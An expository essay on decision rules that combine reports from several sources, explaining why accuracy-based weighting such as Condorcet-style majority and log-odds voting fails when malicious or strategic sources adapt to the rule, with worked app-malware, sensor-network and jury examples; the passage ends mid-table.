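# Strategic and merely incompetent information sources: why accuracy probabilities fail when reports adapt to the decision rule

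## Mistaken sources, strategic sources and the accuracy model

Many decisions depend on a fact that the decision-maker cannot check. Courts hear witnesses, doctors combine test results, navigation services pool drivers' traffic reports, and app stores collect reviews that warn of harmful software. The decision-maker must base one decision on reports from several sources, knowing that some may be wrong. Researchers study this problem in probability theory, decision theory and game theory. The best-known early result dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how often a majority of jurors reaches the correct verdict.

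The standard method assigns each source a probability that its report is correct and gives more weight to the reports of more accurate sources. This works for sources that make mistakes. It fails when a source knows how the decision-maker will use its report and chooses the report for its effect, because the probability that the report is correct then depends on what the source wants. Examples include a reviewer paid by a malware author, an expert adviser with a stake in the advice and, less obviously, a juror who thinks about how the other jurors will vote.

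### Three reports about one app

Someone wants to install an app but cannot tell whether it is malware (software built to do harm). Three sources report on it: a scanning program, a security analyst, and an ordinary user who has tried the app. Each reports either "malware" or "not malware". Wang, Muller and Sun use the same two-option choice to introduce their model of decisions under attack in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, and this section uses the model's basic terms.

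A source is a person, device or program that reports on a fact the decision-maker cannot observe. A report is the option the source names. A decision rule is a function that turns the reports into a decision. Three sources with two options each can produce eight combinations of reports, and a rule assigns one of two decisions to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Examples are "follow the majority", "follow the scanner" and "install unless all three report malware". The accuracy of a source is the probability that its report is correct. Suppose the scanner is right in 80% of cases, the analyst in 70% and the user in 60%.

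### Mistakes, strategy and malice

The user's 60% may be due to carelessness, if she takes a drained battery for a sign of infection. Or the app's developer may have bought her account and be deciding, app by app, what to report from it. The record so far could be identical in both cases, but later reports would differ if the decision-maker changed the rule.

Write X for the fact, R for a source's report and D for the decision rule. An incompetent source errs with probabilities that stay the same whatever the rule is:

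P(R = r | X = x, D) = P(R = r | X = x, D′) for every report r, fact x and pair of rules D and D′.

With two options, two numbers then describe the source completely: how often it reports "malware" when the app is malware, and how often it does so when the app is clean. If the decision-maker switches from majority rule to unanimity, the careless user still mistakes flat batteries for infections at the same rate.

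A strategic source chooses its report in view of the rule. In place of the two numbers stands a strategy,

σ(r | x, D, h, s),

which is the probability that the source picks report r when the fact is x and the rule is D, after a history h of earlier reports and decisions, and with whatever knowledge s it has of the other sources' reports. A source need not make use of all this. But if a change in D can change σ, then P(R | X) is no longer a property of the source alone. Wang and colleagues draw the line in the same place. Honest sources of low competence, in their account, report independently of the decision mechanism, and malicious sources adapt to it.

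So the line does not run between error and lie. Deceit has had a place in the mathematics of testimony for two centuries: Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, trace back to Pierre-Simon Laplace a formula for witnesses who each either tell the truth, with probability t, or lie on purpose. If N such witnesses independently give the same testimony, the probability that it is true comes to

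tᴺ / (tᴺ + (1 − t)ᴺ).

For three witnesses with t = 0.8, the formula gives 98.5%. These witnesses lie deliberately but not strategically, since the chance of a lie is the same every time. The formula would be the same if they were mistaken rather than lying, so such liars count as incompetent sources in the sense used here, though the word sounds odd for a liar.

Not every strategic source is malicious, in the sense of wanting the decision to be wrong. The developer who bought the account wants installations, and if the app is clean, a truthful report serves that aim. The analyst might be strategic from good motives. If he thinks the rule lets too much malware through, he may report "malware" on apps he only half suspects, to move the decision towards what he thinks is right. A better rule could perhaps lead the analyst to report honestly again, but a malicious source will look for weaknesses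 in that rule too.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two assumptions about honest sources. Under the weak assumption, an honest source's report does not depend on the decision rule or on what attackers choose to do. The strong assumption adds that honest reports correspond one to one with correct decisions, which they simplify further by treating the honest report as the correct decision. The careless user satisfies only the weak assumption.

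They present the strong assumption as an idealisation, and no real scanner meets it. It clearly separates the honesty probability (the probability that a source is honest) from the probability that the source's report is correct, which are easy to confuse. Under this assumption, only dishonest sources can report wrongly, so the honesty probability is a lower bound on the probability of a correct report. A source that is honest with probability 0.8 will be right at least 80% of the time, and more often if it sometimes finds the truth useful when dishonest.

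### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's setting has N voters, N odd, who choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where k runs from (N + 1)/2 to N

and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. If p exceeds one half, P(N) rises with N and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P(N) falls towards 0, and at exactly one half it stays put. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give some values. With p = 0.6, three voters are right 64.8% of the time and seven voters 71.0%. With p = 0.8, thirteen voters already reach 99.3%.

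Each vote is correct with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes approaches p by the law of large numbers, so if p is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that the theorem requires the voters' correctness to be independent and every voter to have the same accuracy, above one half. There must also be a fact about which option is correct, and this fact must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or the rule that combines their votes. Each voter's accuracy must not depend on that rule either. This last condition is easy to overlook because the notation already assumes it by writing accuracy as p, with no index for the rule.

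### From one report to a weighted vote

Condorcet's voters are all equally good, and the scanner, the analyst and the user are not. To combine sources of unequal accuracy it helps to begin with a single report. By Bayes' rule, the odds on malware after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(report | malware) / P(report | clean).

If a scanner correctly classifies 80% of malware and 80% of clean software, a "malware" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. When malware and clean software are equally likely beforehand, the report raises the odds of malware from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. When only one app in twenty is malware, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, so the app is still probably clean. The scanner's accuracy equals the probability that a given warning is true only when the starting odds are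 even.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Haenni and Hartmann describe a more careful version of the model, which gives a source one rate of positive reports when the hypothesis is true and another when it is false; both rates are on record for many medical tests. At even starting odds, a scanner that flags 90% of malware and 30% of clean apps is right 80% of the time, the same as the symmetric scanner. But the probability of malware is 75% after it reports "malware" and 12.5% after it reports "not malware". The same report from two equally accurate scanners can therefore justify different decisions.

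For the weighted vote, assume symmetric errors, even starting odds, equal costs for both kinds of wrong decision, and reports that are independent once the fact is fixed. Code the report of source i as xᵢ = +1 for "malware" and −1 for "not malware", and write pᵢ for its accuracy. A "malware" report multiplies the odds on malware by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a "not malware" report divides them by the same amount. Because of independence the factors simply multiply, so that their logarithms add:

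log(odds on malware) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

A decision-maker who wants to be right as often as possible should pick, for each combination of reports, whichever option is more probable given that combination. Here, that means treating the app as malware when the sum is positive and as clean when it is negative. This rule is a weighted majority vote, and wᵢ is the log-odds weight. No rule can do better on average, because none can do better on any one of the eight combinations. If the starting odds are not even, their logarithm is added to the sum as a constant, and if one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold moves away from zero, but neither changes the weights.

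Economists usually credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who considered people "with identical objectives" and possibly different abilities, such as the three department heads who run a firm, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley had proved it independently in 1979. He and Grofman then learned that engineers in pattern recognition and automata theory had known the mathematics for years, and they cite a 1961 thesis on using redundancy to make digital systems more reliable, in which the voters are electronic components. Neither a component nor a department head who shares the firm's goals has any reason to game the vote, so this line of work did not need to consider strategic voters. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, write the rule as the sign of the weighted sum and raise a separate problem,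 that a decision-maker rarely knows the accuracies in full.

With natural logarithms, the weights are ln 4 = 1.386 for the scanner, ln(7/3) = 0.847 for the analyst and ln 1.5 = 0.405 for the user. The analyst and the user together have a weight of 1.253, less than the scanner's alone, so the best rule is to follow the scanner whatever the other two report. The table shows how much this improves on a simple majority.

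| Sources that are right | Probability | Simple majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.336 | right | right |
| Scanner and analyst | 0.224 | right | right |
| Scanner and user | 0.144 | right | right |
| Analyst and user | 0.084 | right | wrong |
| Scanner only | 0.096 | wrong | right |
| Analyst only | 0.056 | wrong | wrong |
| User only | 0.036 | wrong | wrong |
| None | 0.024 | wrong | wrong |
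| Total probability of a right decision | | 0.788 | 0.800 |

The two rules differ only when the scanner disagrees with both other sources. The scanner is right in such a disagreement with probability 0.096 and wrong with probability 0.084, so following it adds 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. A small rise in the user's accuracy, to above 12/19 (about 0.632), removes this gain, because the analyst and the user together then outweigh the scanner and simple majority becomes the best rule. When the user's accuracy is 0.65, simple majority is right 80.7% of the time.

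Weighting votes by accuracy can work better than relying on the best expert. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of the five 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they disagree, so even sources only slightly better than chance can improve the decision.

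A source's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a decision-maker can calculate it once and use it in any group, although the influence it gives the source will depend on who else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman found this independence counterintuitive, but it is very convenient for anyone running a system with many sources. *The robustness of the optimal weighted majority rule to probability distortion* (2009) shows that neither the rule nor the weights change if people distort probabilities in the way that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described.

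An accuracy below one half makes a source's log-odds weight negative, so its report of "malware" counts as evidence that the app is clean. This is sensible for a broken gauge, since a gauge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends ignoring sources with accuracy below one half. A malicious source that knew its weight was negative could push the decision the wrong way by telling the truth.

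The other complication appears with three or more options. In an example from Bai and colleagues, three sources with accuracies of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65 choose among options A, B and C. A is correct, and only the first source chooses it. If one of the other sources chooses B and the other chooses C, the first source prevails. If both choose C, their combined weight exceeds the first source's. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether the two mistaken sources choose the same wrong option, which accuracy figures don't measure.

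### Errors that go together

Multiplying the factors in the derivation was valid only because the errors were independent. Suppose the scanner and the analyst both look the app up in the same database of known malware. If the app isn't in the database, both are likely to miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes and warns that sources can err together even if they don't influence one another, because they relied on the same misleading evidence.

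One repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Given the state of the database, the remaining errors of the scanner and the analyst may well be independent. But Condorcet's theorem also requires each source to be right more often than wrong, and when the database is misleading, both are wrong more often than right. Holding more shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that every source remains competent.

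Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann avoid this problem by assuming only that accuracy lies above one half by any given margin at least as often as it lies below one half by that margin. In their version of the theorem, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but they no longer become infallible. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the shared evidence misleads in one case out of ten and is never neutral, no number of voters will raise the probability of a correct majority above 90%. The encyclopedia entry gives "seemingly honest but lying witnesses" as one example of misleading circumstances. The liar in that example is part of the voters' evidence, and the voters themselves are not strategic.

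Shapley and Grofman show that when voters' errors depend on each other, the best rule can reverse a unanimous vote. In their example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the other two is right with probability q. If q = 0.9, each voter's overall accuracy is 2q/3 = 0.6. Majority vote is right only if both of the other two are right, which has probability q² = 0.81. A unanimous vote must be wrong, since one voter always is, so a rule that follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes is right with probability q² + (1 − q)² = 0.82. For three independent voters with the same accuracy of 0.6, the best rule is a plain majority, so individual accuracies alone do not determine the best rule.

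In a footnote they suggest that such a group could arise if a malicious opponent had just enough resources to deceive one voter or buy him off. Because this opponent deceives or buys off one voter every time, whatever rule is used to combine the votes, the decision-maker can treat unanimity as a warning sign.

For milder dependence, Shapley and Grofman propose sorting the voters into blocs whose members err together, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one source with its own log-odds weight. They also work through an example of nine voters in three districts, with each district like the group just described. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time, while taking the majority in each district and then the majority of districts is right 90.5%. In the app example, a decision-maker who knew about the shared database would count the scanner and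 the analyst as closer to one source than two.

### A witness who sometimes answers at random

An accuracy of 0.8 does not reveal whether a source half-knows everything or knows some things and guesses the rest. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a model of testimony that separates knowing from guessing, and Haenni and Hartmann set it out beside several rivals. With probability ρ the witness is reliable, and then the report matches the fact. Otherwise the witness answers at random, and reports "malware" with some probability a whether or not the app is malware. So

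P("malware" | malware) = ρ + (1 − ρ)a,
P("malware" | clean) = (1 − ρ)a.

If the random answer is a fair coin toss (a = ½), the accuracy is (1 + ρ)/2. The scanner's accuracy of 0.8 then means it is reliable 60% of the time, the analyst's 0.7 means 40%, and the user's 0.6 means only 20%. The log-odds weights do not change. If a is not ½, the two kinds of report differ in value. For example, if a witness always says "malware" when he has no idea, his "not malware" reports are more informative.

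The model also lets the decision-maker use the reports to learn about the witnesses as well as the app. Suppose two witnesses are each reliable with probability 0.6 and otherwise toss a fair coin, and the decision-maker starts with even odds that the app is malware. If both report "malware", the probability that a given witness is reliable rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. If they contradict each other, it drops to 0.375.

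These results depend on the assumption that an unreliable witness reports at random, as if by tossing a coin. Such a witness has no interest in the outcome, so witnesses are unlikely to agree unless they are reporting the truth. Suppose instead that with probability 1 − ρ the witness knows the decision rule and picks whichever report serves them. Then ρ becomes an honesty probability in the sense of Wang and colleagues, and dishonest witnesses can agree on purpose.

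### Weights from estimated accuracies

The decision-maker has to estimate how accurate her sources are, usually from a track record, and might reasonably fear that weights based on slightly wrong estimates will lead to badly wrong decisions. Bai and colleagues studied this problem. They call a source's true accuracy its trustworthiness and the decision-maker's estimate of it trust. They ask what happens when estimates are unbiased, meaning that sources with an estimate of 0.7 are right 70% of the time on average, though some are more accurate than others.

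Their main theorem is reassuring because it shows that, with unbiased estimates, the accuracy the decision-maker expects to achieve equals, on average, the accuracy she does achieve, however widely the true values scatter. The estimates determine the weights, and the weights determine the rule. The probability that a fixed rule decides correctly is a sum of products like the probabilities in the table above, and each source's true accuracy appears only once in each product, as pᵢ or as 1 − pᵢ. So if the true values vary independently around the estimates, averaging over them replaces each true value with its estimate.

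Unbiased estimates still cost something compared with knowing the true values. Bai and colleagues bound the loss. If each true accuracy lies within δᵢ of its estimate pᵢ, and A is the accuracy that the decision-maker expects, the average loss is at most

(1 − A)/2 × Σ δᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

For the scanner, analyst and user, with every δᵢ at 0.05 and A = 0.8, the bound on the loss is 5.4 percentage points. This is well above the average loss of about 1.1 points across the extreme cases, in which each true accuracy is at one end of its range. In their simulations, the number of sources hardly affected the loss, while the spread of the true accuracies had a much larger effect.

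The loss is small because most estimation errors change no decision. With any estimate of the user's accuracy between 0.5 and 0.632, the rule still follows the scanner. Estimating it at 0.65 when it is really 0.6 turns the rule into simple majority, which loses 1.2 points in one step. Bai and colleagues describe this pattern as a staircase of plateaus, with the highest around the true values. In their numerical examples, overestimates tended to do more harm than underestimates, though they present this only as a tendency. Here, underestimating the scanner's accuracy at 0.75 loses the same 1.2 points.

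For incompetent sources, the accuracy model yields the best possible rule when its conditions hold, gets some value from weak sources, and still works with rough estimates. Some sources even have guaranteed error rates, such as the randomised tests for prime numbers that Haenni and Hartmann mention. These tests always pass a prime and pass a composite number only by chance. In the Miller–Rabin test, that chance is at most one in four per round, so a composite number passes ten independent rounds with probability below one in a million.

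Bai and colleagues call a source's accuracy an "intrinsic quality" whatever its cause, and they list the honesty of an agent in a rating system as one possible cause. The description fits the scanner, which will misread the same files at the same rate next week whether its weight is 1.386 or zero. The owner of a bought account, however, can look up the account's weight before deciding what to report.

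## Why no fixed accuracy describes a strategic source

Suppose the decision-maker wants to give the bought account a weight. The formula asks for an accuracy, so she consults the record and finds that the account has been right about 60% of apps, which gives a weight of 0.405. But the owner built up this record under an earlier rule. When the new weight changes the rule, he is free to change his reports. The argument against using his accuracy has three steps:

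1. To work out the weights, the decision-maker needs P(report | fact) for every source.
2. A strategic source picks its reports in view of the rule, so its P(report | fact) can differ from one rule to the next.
3. The weights are part of the rule. The decision-maker would have to know the rule before she could find the number from which she means to derive it.

A source's accuracy under decision rule D is p(D), and W(q) is the rule that the log-odds formula gives for an accuracy of q. An incompetent source has the same accuracy q under every rule, so W(q) is the best rule and remains the best after the decision maker adopts it. With a strategic source, she measures p(D₀) under the old rule D₀ and adopts the new rule D₁ = W(p(D₀)). The source's accuracy then becomes p(D₁), which may be far from p(D₀). An estimate q is still correct after she adopts W(q) only if p(W(q)) = q.

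A longer record does not help. Bai and colleagues' theorem on estimated accuracies assumes that the true accuracies stay fixed when the decision-maker changes the weights. Even a million past reports would only give her a very precise estimate of p(D₀), the source's accuracy under the old rule, when she needs its accuracy under the new one.

### One source under two rules

Wang and colleagues show how much the accuracy can change with an example of three sources and three options, A, B and C, of which A is correct. The first source is honest and says A. The second is malicious and says B. The third is also malicious and has not yet reported.

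One possible rule is to let the third source settle the disagreement by choosing whichever option it names. The third source then names B. A decision-maker who suspects this might choose the opposite of what the third source says, but then it says A and the decision is still B.

| Rule | Third source's report | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the third source | B | 0 | B (wrong) |
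| Reverse the third source | A | 1 | B (wrong) |

The source's aim and knowledge are the same in both rows, and so is the fact. Its accuracy goes from 0 to 1 because the rule changed, and the decision is wrong under both rules. Calling the source 50% accurate would describe its behaviour under neither rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probability of receiving a particular report is undefined because it depends on the attacker, and that a rule should not be based on it.

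The third source's influence causes the problem. After the other two have reported, the rule still leaves some decisions open, and a malicious source that knows the rule and the other reports can pick the worst of them. The decision-maker could remove that influence by choosing A whatever the third source says. That would be right here but wrong in the mirror-image case, where B is correct and only the second source is honest, and she would see the same reports in both cases. To choose between those two risks, she needs some idea of how likely each source is to be honest, and Wang and colleagues base their rule on that probability instead of on accuracy.

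### Why reversing a probable liar fails

It is tempting to read a probable liar backwards, like the gauge that is wrong 70% of the time.

A single source reports whether an app is malware or clean software, and the two are equally likely. With probability 0.4, the source is honest and reports the truth. Otherwise it is malicious, meaning that it knows the truth and the decision rule and wants the decision to be wrong. If a malicious source always lies, the source's accuracy is 0.4 and its log-odds weight is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. Because the weight is negative, the decision-maker reverses the report and is right 60% of the time.

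But once she reverses reports, a lie helps her, so malicious sources switch to telling the truth. Honest sources already do, so every report is now correct, and she makes the wrong decision every time by reversing them. If she had believed the reports, she would have been right 40% of the time even if all the malicious sources lied.

If she handles many apps, with a new source of this kind for each, she may notice that the reports have become perfectly accurate and start to believe them. The malicious sources then go back to lying, and she is right 40% of the time, so reversing the reports again looks better. Each of her accuracy figures, 0.4 and 1, was correct for the rule she was using when she collected it.

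To find the equilibrium, let t be the probability that a malicious source tells the truth. The accuracy is then

0.4 + 0.6t.

If this exceeds one half, the decision-maker gains by following the report, and malicious sources would do better to lie more. If it is below one half, she gains by reversing it, and they would do better to lie less. The two sides are at rest only when 0.4 + 0.6t = ½, which gives t = 1/6. Malicious sources tell the truth one time in six, the accuracy is exactly one half, and a report of "malware" leaves the odds at 1:1. The decision-maker can do no better than ignore it. (The malicious source may lie more about malware than about clean apps, as long as its two rates of truth-telling average one sixth. The report is worthless in all these versions.)

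The same calculation works for any honesty probability. If that probability is above one half, malicious sources cannot lower the report's accuracy to one half even by lying every time, so the decision-maker follows the report and is right at least as often as the source is honest. If it is below one half, they can lower the accuracy to one half, and she can do no better than a coin toss. The table compares these results with those for an incompetent source whose accuracy equals the honesty probability.

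| Accuracy or honesty probability | Right decisions with an incompetent source | Right decisions she can guarantee when the source may be malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

In the lower two rows the columns agree. If a source is honest with probability 0.8, its report is believed. A malicious source facing that rule always lies, so the accuracy is 0.8, and it remains correct when the decision rule uses it. In the upper rows, only an accuracy of one half remains correct when used. Its log-odds weight is zero, so a source that is certainly malicious is worth nothing as evidence.

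### The same balance in sensor networks

Engineers who study sabotaged sensors have arrived at the same balance. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, consider sensors that each send one bit, "signal present" or "signal absent", to a fusion centre that makes the decision. An attacker controls a share α of the sensors. A compromised sensor turns a finding of "absent" into "present" with probability a, and a finding of "present" into "absent" with probability b. Let d be the rate at which sensors detect a signal that is there, and f the rate at which they find one that is not. Then for a sensor picked at random,

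P("present" | present) − P("present" | absent) = (d − f)(1 − α(a + b)).

The reports carry no information when this difference is zero, which happens when α(a + b) = 1. This condition does not depend on the quality of the sensors, d − f, so buying better sensors would not help. If the attacker controls 60% of the sensors and flips both kinds of finding equally often, the reports become uninformative at a flipping rate of 5/6. Each compromised sensor then passes on its true finding one time in six, as in the app example. The attacker needs at least half the sensors to make the reports uninformative, and with exactly half must flip every finding from them.

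Kailkhura and colleagues also find that when α(a + b) is above 1, a centre that knows the attack does best by reading the reports backwards, declaring a signal when few sensors report one. Reversal is therefore the right response to a fixed, known strategy, but an attacker who expects it will lie less to keep α(a + b) from rising above 1. In their analysis, an attacker with less than half of the sensors flips every report, and one with more than half flips just enough to make the reports worthless.

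The same number is missing in later work. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), combining the reports optimally requires the centre to know which sensors are compromised and how often they flip their findings. Since it rarely knows this, it may have to settle for a worse rule. In *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015), the attackers optimise the flipping rate, and the best rate behaved bimodally in simulations. A rate chosen this way is a poor candidate for a constant in the defender's formula.

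### When the source is certainly an opponent

The economics paper *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about a sender who can lie without penalty to a receiver with opposed interests. In any equilibrium, the message is uninformative and the receiver ignores it. The receiver could use an informative message to do better, which would leave the sender worse off, so the sender would prefer to send an uninformative one. In the app example, a 60% chance that the source is malicious is enough to produce the same result.

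Crawford illustrates the danger of reversal with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, truthfully signaling his position. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, so he reverses the message, chooses that road and is caught.

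Crawford points out that equilibrium theory has trouble with such stories, since in equilibrium nobody would pay attention to the fires. Yet deception succeeds in practice, even between enemies. His earlier paper, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003), addresses this by letting some players reason imperfectly. It finds cases where fully rational players exploit the others, and cases where the rational players mix their strategies in a way that protects everyone. Reversing a report can therefore work against an opponent who misjudges the receiver. But the receiver then needs to know how the opponent reasons about her, which a record of true and false messages does not show, so Cao Cao could have known exactly how often Kongming had bluffed before and still have chosen the wrong road.

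### What a negative weight does in a group

When there are several sources, giving one a negative weight can also undermine the reports of the trustworthy ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three sources have honesty probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, which the log-odds formula converts to weights of 0.619, 0.405 and −0.323.

Suppose the first source says B and the second says A. If the third says B, option B totals 0.619 − 0.323 = 0.296 and option A totals 0.405, so the decision is A. If the third says A, option A totals 0.405 − 0.323 = 0.082 and option B totals 0.619, so the decision is B. Whenever the first two disagree, the third source, which is the least trusted, determines the decision by naming the option it does not want.

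With two options, the rule with the negative weight would be right 66.3% of the time if dishonest sources always lied. Ignoring the third source means following the first, since it outweighs the second, and that is right 65% of the time. So under that assumption, the negative weight adds 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

Now suppose the malicious sources adapt to the rule. If the first two sources are both honest, they agree and the decision is right. If only one of them is honest, the other contradicts it and the third source decides. The rule turns a true report from the third source into the wrong decision, so a malicious third source tells the truth, as an honest one would, and the decision is wrong either way. If neither of the first two is honest, both lie and the decision is wrong. The decision is therefore right only when the first two are both honest, which has probability 0.65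 × 0.60 = 0.39. To gain 1.3 points, the decision-maker has risked losing 26 points compared with ignoring the third source.

Bai and colleagues advise ignoring such sources, which avoids this loss. The rule that Wang and colleagues propose also ignores the third source here.

### A Bayesian can always name a number

A Bayesian, who expresses every uncertainty as a probability, can object that this argument would also stop her from assigning a probability to the fact, which she doesn't know either, and nobody accepts that. She can list the strategies the source might be using, give each a probability and average over them to get a value of P(report | fact) for any source, however devious. In her view, Wang and colleagues call that probability undefined only because they refuse to do the averaging.

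She is right that the number exists. But the strategies on her list take the rule as one of their inputs, so her average does too:

P(r | x, D) = Σ P(σ) σ(r | x, D), summed over the strategies σ.

(For brevity, the formula here omits the history and the source's knowledge of other reports.) The averaging gives her one accuracy for each rule, but using the log-odds formula to find the best rule requires a single accuracy that holds for all the candidate rules.

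Take the source with an honesty probability of 0.4, and suppose that a share q of malicious sources lie from habit, whatever the rule, while the rest adapt. If the decision-maker follows reports, both kinds lie and the accuracy is 0.4 for every value of q. If she reverses them, only the habitual liars still lie, and she is right with probability 0.6q. Reversing beats a coin toss only if 0.6q is above one half, so more than five in six malicious sources would have to be habitual liars. She cannot learn whether they are from the record she collected while following reports. Because the accuracy under that rule does not depend on q, even a thousand reports would not change her opinion about it. To learn more, she would have to start reversing reports and see how often she is right.

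A Bayesian who accounts for the source's adaptation can still choose well. For each rule, she estimates how the source would probably respond and how often the decision would then be right, and she picks the rule with the best result. This method is sound, and it shows that probability still applies to strategic sources. But it is less convenient than the accuracy model, because she needs beliefs about how each source would respond to every rule she might use, instead of one number per source. There are 256 possible rules with three sources and 2¹⁰²⁴ with ten, a number of more than 300 digits. In practice she has to assume something general about how sources respond, for example that they do whatever hurts her most, and her answer will depend heavily on that assumption.

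### When one number is enough

A single accuracy can serve well even for a strategic source, most simply when the decision rule stays the same. If the decision-maker only wants to predict next week's reports under this week's rule, the record is a fair guide, as long as the source's aims and knowledge also stay the same. The record is no longer a fair guide once she uses the prediction to change the rule's weights.

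A fixed accuracy can also describe a strategic source when the decision rule is secret. Kailkhura and colleagues consider attackers who don't know how the fusion centre combines the reports, and assume that they try to make each report as misleading as possible. When a signal is as likely to be present as absent, these attackers flip every finding. When it is present nine times out of ten, and the sensors detect 80% of signals with 10% false alarms, they always report "absent". Neither choice depends on the centre's rule, so the centre can treat the attackers as incompetent sources with a known error rate. If they flip every finding and control 60% of the sensors, the centre can still learn from the reports by reading each one as its opposite.

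Everything then depends on keeping the rule secret. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers know the rule, and cite the advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology against relying on secrecy for security. The decisions may also reveal the rule. A malware author who controls a few accounts can submit harmless apps, vary the reports on them and see which apps the store blocks.

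A source may also be slow to adapt. Against sources with an honesty probability of 0.4, reversing their reports gains 10 percentage points over a coin toss while the malicious ones keep lying, and loses 50 points once they have switched to the truth. Reversal therefore beats a coin toss overall if the decision-maker makes more than five decisions before the switch for every one she makes between the switch and noticing it. Someone who changes her rule often and checks the results quickly might manage that. But she has to estimate how fast the sources learn, and she can't do that from her record of their accuracy under the old rule.

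These exceptions explain why a rule can do well in tests and fail in use. Muller, Wang and Sun (2020), in *Provably robust decisions based on potentially malicious sources of information*, warn that a model that looks accurate in tests on attacks may still be open to manipulation. A test on recorded attacks applies a new rule to malicious reports that were meant to beat the old one. Because the reports stay fixed when the rule changes, the test treats the attackers as incompetent sources.

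### The Lucas critique

Economists know this argument from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters of the time estimated the parameters of an economic model from past data, then held them fixed while simulating the effects of different policies. Lucas objected that the parameters reflect the decisions of households and firms, which depend on the policy they expect, so the parameters change when the policy does. For example, data from a period of steady inflation can show a stable trade-off between inflation and output, even though permanently higher inflation would leave output unchanged. Better estimates would not solve the problem, because even the true values would change with the policy. Lucas proposed treating the parameters as a function of the policy, much as p(D) is a function of the rule. He accepted that the existing models could forecast well in the short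 term, and noted that people learn about an unannounced policy only gradually. The households and firms in his examples change their behaviour because they are making sensible plans, not because they want to defeat the government, and that is enough to make the old parameters useless for choosing a policy.

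## How jurors and advisers change their reports when the rule changes

Even when all jurors want the right verdict, how they should vote depends on how the court counts their votes. Condorcet's theorem assumes what economists call sincere voting, in which each juror votes for the verdict they would choose if their vote alone settled the case. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that sincere voting by everyone can fail to be an equilibrium even when all the voters share the same goal.

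Jurors may vote differently under different rules because a vote matters only when it changes the outcome. A juror whose vote would do so is pivotal, and being pivotal is evidence about what the other jurors saw, because it depends on how they voted.

### Twelve jurors and a unanimity rule

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty. Each of twelve jurors forms a private impression of the case, called a signal, which is right 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The signals are independent given the defendant's actual guilt or innocence. The court convicts if all twelve vote guilty and acquits otherwise. Every juror wants a conviction if guilt is more probable than not, and an acquittal otherwise.

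Suppose a juror has an innocent signal and the other eleven vote their signals. Her vote matters only if all eleven vote guilty, because any innocent vote leads to acquittal. In that case, their signals put the odds on guilt at 4¹¹ to 1. Her own signal divides the odds by four, which leaves them at about a million to one, so she should vote guilty.

But if every juror reasons this way and always votes guilty, the eleven guilty votes tell her nothing, and she should go back to her own signal. In the equilibrium where all jurors behave alike and still pay attention to their signals, a juror with a guilty signal votes guilty, and one with an innocent signal votes guilty with some probability z. The chance of a guilty vote is then

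u = 0.8 + 0.2z if the defendant is guilty,
v = 0.2 + 0.8z if the defendant is innocent.

A juror with an innocent signal will mix only if she is indifferent, so guilt and innocence must be equally probable when she is pivotal:

0.2u¹¹ = 0.8v¹¹.

So u/v is the eleventh root of 4, about 1.134, which gives z ≈ 0.81. The table compares this equilibrium with honest voting, a rule requiring seven guilty votes to convict, and a juror who decides alone.

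| Rule and voting | Convicts if innocent | Convicts if guilty | Right verdicts | Right votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all vote their signals | 0.0000004% | 6.9% | 53.4% | 80% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 13.9% | 62.8% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
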